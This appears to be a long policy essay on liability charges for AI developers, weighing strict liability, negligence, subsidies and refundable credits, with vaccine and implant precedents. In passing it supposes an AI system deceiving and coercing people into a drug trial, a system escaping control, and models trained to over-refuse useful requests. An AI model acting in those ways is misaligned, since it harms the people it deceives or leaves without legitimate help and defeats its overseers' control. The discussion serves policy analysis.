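There is no credible numerical estimate of r. Ord estimated the size of the other dangers but not the share that AI would remove, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their numbers to illustrate a theory.

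To offset Jones's 1% benchmark, AI would have to remove 1 percentage point of other risk, or about 30% of the risk Ord estimates from engineered pandemics. By his estimates, ending the risks from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics would remove only about 0.3 points in total.

More than half of Ord's risk from causes other than AI comes from his "unforeseen" and "other" categories. Nobody can plan a defence against an unforeseen danger, and AI could make some of the "other" risks worse, for example by helping a tyrant stay in power. If AI halved the risk from engineered pandemics and eliminated the risks from nuclear war and climate change, r would be about 1.9 percentage points over the century. For people alive today, that would offset a one-time AI risk of only about 0.4%.

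Developers could raise r by choosing what to work on. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends differential technological development, or developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of this could be quite valuable if very powerful AI arrives soon. Project Glasswing applies the same idea by giving defenders a head start.

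Much of this protective work doesn't require a more dangerous model, so it can't offset the risk such a model adds. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

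## Should benefits reduce the charge or be rewarded separately?

When a benefit properly counts against expected deaths, a government can credit the developer by lowering the charge, or it can collect the charge in full and pay for the benefit separately. A developer that causes $5 billion of expected damage and gives outsiders $1 billion of benefits pays a net $4 billion either way. But the method can affect how safe developers make their systems and which useful features they withhold.

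Lawyers have mostly treated this as a choice between strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so the rule resembles a full risk charge. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a careful developer pays nothing.

### Negligence as an allowance for benefits

Ramakrishnan objects to making developers bear all the costs of work whose benefits they only partly capture, so he prefers negligence to strict liability. Under negligence, a court can consider those benefits when deciding whether the developer's conduct was justified. He thinks this matters especially for general-purpose models, because their benefits spread widely and their developers can't foresee every misuse.

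In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's crypto wallet. In another, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal spreads malware to many more computers. A strictly liable developer would pay for both crimes, though it only offered a good tutor and a good email tool. Ramakrishnan also imagines a chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, after which the patient dies. A developer that had to pay for every such death might withdraw the chatbot even if doctors who used it made fewer mistakes overall.

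He doesn't want to excuse obvious failures. If a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction alone.

The argument about benefits goes back to *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), by the law professor Keith Hylton. The paper argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on whether people impose similar risks on one another, and on how far an activity's benefits and risks fall on outsiders. His *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect* (2024) illustrates this with court decisions. Blasting with explosives does outsiders far more harm than good, so courts apply strict liability. Drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, so courts apply negligence. A burst pipe can flood the neighbours, but everyone needs a water supply, and the court in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913) exempted it from strict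 liability. Courts are even more lenient towards rescuers, whose conduct counts against them only if it was reckless.

Whether AI is more like blasting or driving depends on how large its risks and spillovers are. People who don't use AI also impose no comparable risk on its developers, which favours strict liability by Hylton's reasoning.

The main weakness of negligence is that a careful developer pays nothing for the risk that remains after its precautions. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even if courts applied the negligence test perfectly, people would do too much of any activity whose reasonable risks fall on others. A developer that took every precaution a court could ask for but still added a 0.01% risk of killing all Americans would owe nothing, even though the expected damages would be $340 billion.

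Ramakrishnan's examples are mostly ordinary injuries, and a government could leave those to negligence law while charging separately for the risk of mass death. He considers a similar compromise, strict liability for abnormally dangerous abilities such as designing new pathogens, but thinks courts would struggle to draw the line. For example, they would have to decide whether finding flaws in complex code belongs in the same class as running a cyberattack. A charge equal to expected damages avoids that decision, because the developer of a model that adds a thousandth as much risk pays a thousandth as much, but it requires an estimate of each model's risk.

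### The full charge with a separate subsidy

Steven Shavell accepts that some dangerous activities benefit outsiders but still prefers strict liability. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), he imagines a blasting firm that does $5,000 of harm on each job and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefits, perhaps by hiring people who would be more likely to commit crimes if unemployed.

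The firm's price should rise by $4,000, the net harm. Strict liability raises it by $5,000, so customers order too little blasting, while under negligence it doesn't rise at all, so they order too much. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy raises the price by the right amount. Negligence would produce the right price only if the benefits equaled the harm.

If a subsidy is impossible, the better rule is the one with the smaller pricing error. When demand is linear, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error. Strict liability gets the price wrong by $1,000 and negligence by $4,000, so negligence causes 16 times as much loss. Negligence does better only when the benefits to outsiders are more than half the harm.

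If AI's risk of catastrophe is 1%, Jones's benchmark, negligence is the better rule only if spillovers exceed $1.7 trillion a year, which is about nine times Acemoglu's forecast of all the gains from AI. At a risk of 0.01%, spillovers of $17 billion a year would be enough. The comparison is rough, because part of the risk doesn't depend on how many people use AI, but it shows that the case for negligence is much weaker for someone who thinks the risk is high.

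Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies the same reasoning to AI. He would hold developers responsible for the whole risk and reward the most beneficial kinds of AI work through grants, tax credits and prizes. He points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. In his view, letting developers leave some of the risk to others makes sense only if both charging them for it would reduce the benefits to others more than it reduced the danger, and the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits.

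Since liability is of little use after a catastrophe, Weil would have courts award damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

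This recovers the full $2 billion only if every such risk produces a near miss and a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, a developer expects to pay $200 million. Weil acknowledges that his method works badly if near misses are unlikely. He also proposes requiring developers to buy insurance, with more required for models with more dangerous abilities, so that they would pay before anything goes wrong.

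Another way to lower the charge is to cap it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. Weil opposes a cap for AI because developers most need to prevent the largest harms. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage but the law capped payment at $10 billion, a developer would pay for only 1% of the damage and would have little financial reason to prevent it.

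### Useful answers that a subsidy doesn't protect

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop developers from suppressing particular useful behaviours. Suppose a user asks a model for code that a criminal could use to hurt someone. The answer is worth $5 to the user and does $1 of expected harm to others. If the user pays a flat monthly subscription, the developer earns nothing extra by answering. A strictly liable developer therefore saves $1 by refusing, and society loses a net gain of $4. A grant of $1 billion a year doesn't change this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers. Under negligence, a court that weighed the $5 against the $1 would find the answer justified.

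Ramakrishnan makes the same point about questions on safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves might train its model to refuse far too often. Some users of consumer chatbots have mental-health problems, so strict liability could also push developers away from those products and towards equally profitable sales to businesses.

A subsidy for each useful kind of answer would solve the problem, but officials would need to know what each was worth. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could run it well. He says that measuring outside benefits may be too hard even for cars, and general-purpose models have many more uses. Paying the subsidy after each lawsuit might be easier, but it would amount to a government compensation scheme for AI injuries. There would then be little point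 in making victims sue developers first.

This is a good objection to relying on general grants, but customers could pay for some of these answers themselves. The $5 in the example goes to a user, so a developer could answer such questions in a more expensive version of its product, and would attract customers from developers that refused. The market doesn't solve the problem when the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer. For example, a vaccine researcher may ask questions that look dangerous but whose answers may help millions of people. The government could give the researcher a grant to buy access at a price that covers the developer's risk. Officials would have to judge the research, as they already do when they award grants, but they wouldn't have to judge each answer.

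A charge limited to mass death would also affect far fewer answers than liability for every injury. It would give developers no reason to suppress advice about medicine doses, though it could still make them too cautious about biology.

### Why consumer surplus needs a different remedy

Shavell also counts some gains to customers as external benefits. In his example, a railway can't collect the full value of its service to a town because it doesn't know how much each traveller would pay. That may be a good reason to help the railway open a line, but it isn't a reason to pay it for every passenger.

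Spillover benefits don't affect buyers' or sellers' decisions, so people buy too little unless the price reflects them. Consumer surplus goes to the buyers, who consider it when deciding whether to buy. If the price covers the product's costs and damage, everyone who values the product at more than those costs already buys it.

The earlier product does $30 of damage per user. At a price of $30, it has 70 million users, with an average surplus of $35 each. If the government mistook this surplus for a spillover and paid a subsidy of $35 per user, the subsidy would more than cancel the charge. Competition could then push the price to zero, and another 30 million people would use the product. They would value it at $15 on average but do $30 of damage each, a net loss of $450 million. If each user did create $10 of benefits for outsiders, a $10 subsidy would correctly lower the price to $20.

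Consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, matters when a fixed charge would close a product whose total benefits exceed its costs and damage. The remedy is a public payment that doesn't rise with use, made only in such cases. A developer that can already cover its charge doesn't need the payment, however much its users gain. Letting a developer set different prices for different customers may keep the product available without public money.

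Such payments would be hard to set because estimates of consumer surplus differ more than tenfold. A developer asking for help also has an incentive to cite the highest estimate and to say that it would close without the money.

### What each method does to safety

Suppose a developer causes $3 billion of expected damage and gives other people $3.2 billion of benefits. It could spend $0.4 billion on safety to cut the expected damage to $2 billion without making its system less useful. Society would gain $0.6 billion. The table shows whether the developer would gain too.

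| Rule | Payment without the safety work | Payment with it | Developer's gain after spending $0.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge, no credit | $3 billion | $2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Charge only on damage above $3.2 billion | $0 | $0 | −$0.4 billion |
| Full charge with a fixed, refundable credit of $3.2 billion | Receives $0.2 billion | Receives $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Negligence, if courts would require the work | $3 billion | $0 | $2.6 billion |
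| Negligence, if courts would not require it | $0 | $0 | −$0.4 billion |

If the government charges only for damage above the benefits, a developer whose benefits exceed the damage owes nothing whether or not it makes its system safer, so it has no financial reason to do so. A separate credit for the benefits keeps the incentive if its size doesn't depend on the damage and the government pays out any credit left over after the charge. Without that refund, a developer whose credit exceeded its charge would owe nothing, and safety work would again save it no money.

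Refunds could be unpopular because, in the example, the government would pay $1.2 billion to a company whose work still causes $2 billion of expected damage. But the payment is for benefits to other people, and the developer is still charged a dollar for each dollar of expected damage.

The size of a fixed credit doesn't affect the developer's incentive to do safety work. The developer would gain $0.6 billion from that work whether the credit was $1 billion or $5 billion. An error in measuring benefits could keep a harmful developer in business or close a useful one, but it wouldn't distort the decision about safety work.

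Negligence works well here if courts know about the precaution and would require it. Shavell points out that courts often can't check, for example, how well a blasting firm trains its staff, whereas a strictly liable firm saves money by taking any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Weil adds that negligence requires only well-established safety practices, so it gives developers little reason to look for new ones. That is a serious weakness for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

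But a fixed credit doesn't solve the problem of suppressed behaviour. Suppose the same safety work also makes the model refuse useful requests, which costs outsiders $0.7 billion. The total cost is then $1.1 billion, which is more than the $1 billion of damage avoided. The developer still does the work because its credit hasn't changed, and society loses $0.1 billion. Lowering the credit by $0.7 billion would correct this, but somebody would have to measure the lost benefit.

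### Vaccines before 1986

Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as an example of useful products that liability has probably driven from the market. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, faced only nine new lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

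In 1986 Congress set up a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for it. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, wrote in 2015 that protecting manufacturers from liability had revived the market and that several new vaccines had followed.

Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people, so sales revenue leaves out much of the vaccines' value. This makes them a good example of a useful product whose liability can exceed its earnings. But the potential liability wasn't a measure of expected damages, and an accurate charge might have been far smaller, because later research didn't support many of the claims that the vaccine had caused permanent brain damage.

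The 1986 law kept vaccines on sale but somewhat weakened manufacturers' incentive to make them safe. The tax is 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so a manufacturer that makes a safer vaccine doesn't pay less. Manufacturers can still be liable for production errors and inadequate warnings.

### Materials for medical implants

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured what happened when liability drove away suppliers of a necessary material. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued silicone suppliers. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the market for all kinds of implants.

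Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures wouldn't drive the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and the gap grew as more suppliers left. Data on devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration also showed a decline.

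Patients might have lost trust in implants, reducing demand, so Galasso and Luo also compared American companies with foreign ones, which faced similar changes in demand but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Implant patenting by American companies fell significantly relative to that of foreign companies. Patenting of polymers didn't fall, and their published version (2022) reports the same result.

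Implants provided only a small part of the suppliers' revenue, and a company will leave a small market if the liability is greater than its profit there, even if patients gain much more than it earns. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices would have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate doesn't subtract the value of any injuries avoided. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they didn't help design or make the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

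An AI developer that sells a general-purpose model to small medical companies could be in a similar position to DuPont. If those companies went bankrupt, injured patients would sue the developer, which might decide to stop selling to medical companies. But an exemption would be riskier for AI, because a developer strongly influences how dangerous its model is, whereas polymer suppliers had little influence over implant design.

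The vaccine and implant cases are evidence of what can happen when liability is unpredictable and much larger than the seller's earnings, but the implant study doesn't show that liability usually harms innovation. Galasso and Luo cite Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's finding that large American companies with higher liability costs tended to spend more on research. In their own earlier research, they found that states that reduced doctors' liability had less medical-device patenting afterwards, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer devices. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, they also found that lawsuits over devices appeared to lead companies to develop safer ones and didn't slow their patenting.

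### When developers underestimate the danger

Even a full charge may fail if developers disagree with the government about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society. The developer can release its product to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of users.

Suppose a regulator thinks a product has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, while the developer thinks the chance is 0.1%. The product is worth $0.5 billion, and the developer can collect all of it. If the developer pays only after the harm occurs, it expects to pay $0.1 billion and releases the product. By the regulator's estimate, society loses $0.5 billion on average. Charging the developer $1 billion in advance, the regulator's estimate of the expected damage, would prevent the release.

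Charging developers in advance can still lead to the wrong amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and a profitable release to follow, so it wants to test on more people than it should. The regulator could correct for this if it knew how optimistic each developer was. But developers keep their expectations private, and in the model they could lower their taxes by pretending to be more worried than they are. The best single tax per user suits the average developer, so most others would still test on the wrong number of people.

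In the model, the solution is for the regulator to limit the number of testers and then decide whether to allow a full release. This works even if the developer couldn't pay for all the harm it might do. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that some unusual taxes and subsidies would also work, such as a large payment to developers that choose the right number of testers, so their result is a case against a simple tax per user rather than all financial incentives.

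Limiting the number of testers does little to reduce dangers that don't depend on the number of users, such as the system escaping. To reduce those, the regulator would have to act before the developer built or used the system.

The regulator's task is also easier in the model than in reality. In the model, every user values the product equally, the regulator knows that value, and the developer collects all of it. A real regulator that approved or refused AI systems would have to estimate their benefits as well as their risks. With a full charge, it would need to estimate only the damage and any spillovers it wanted to reward, while customers decided what the product was worth to them.

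Both approaches depend on honest information about the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. This is one reason he wants government or independent experts to check their work in advance. A charge could create the same problem, because a developer that discovered a new danger would owe more. One remedy would be to start with a high charge and reduce it only when independent tests show that the risk is lower.
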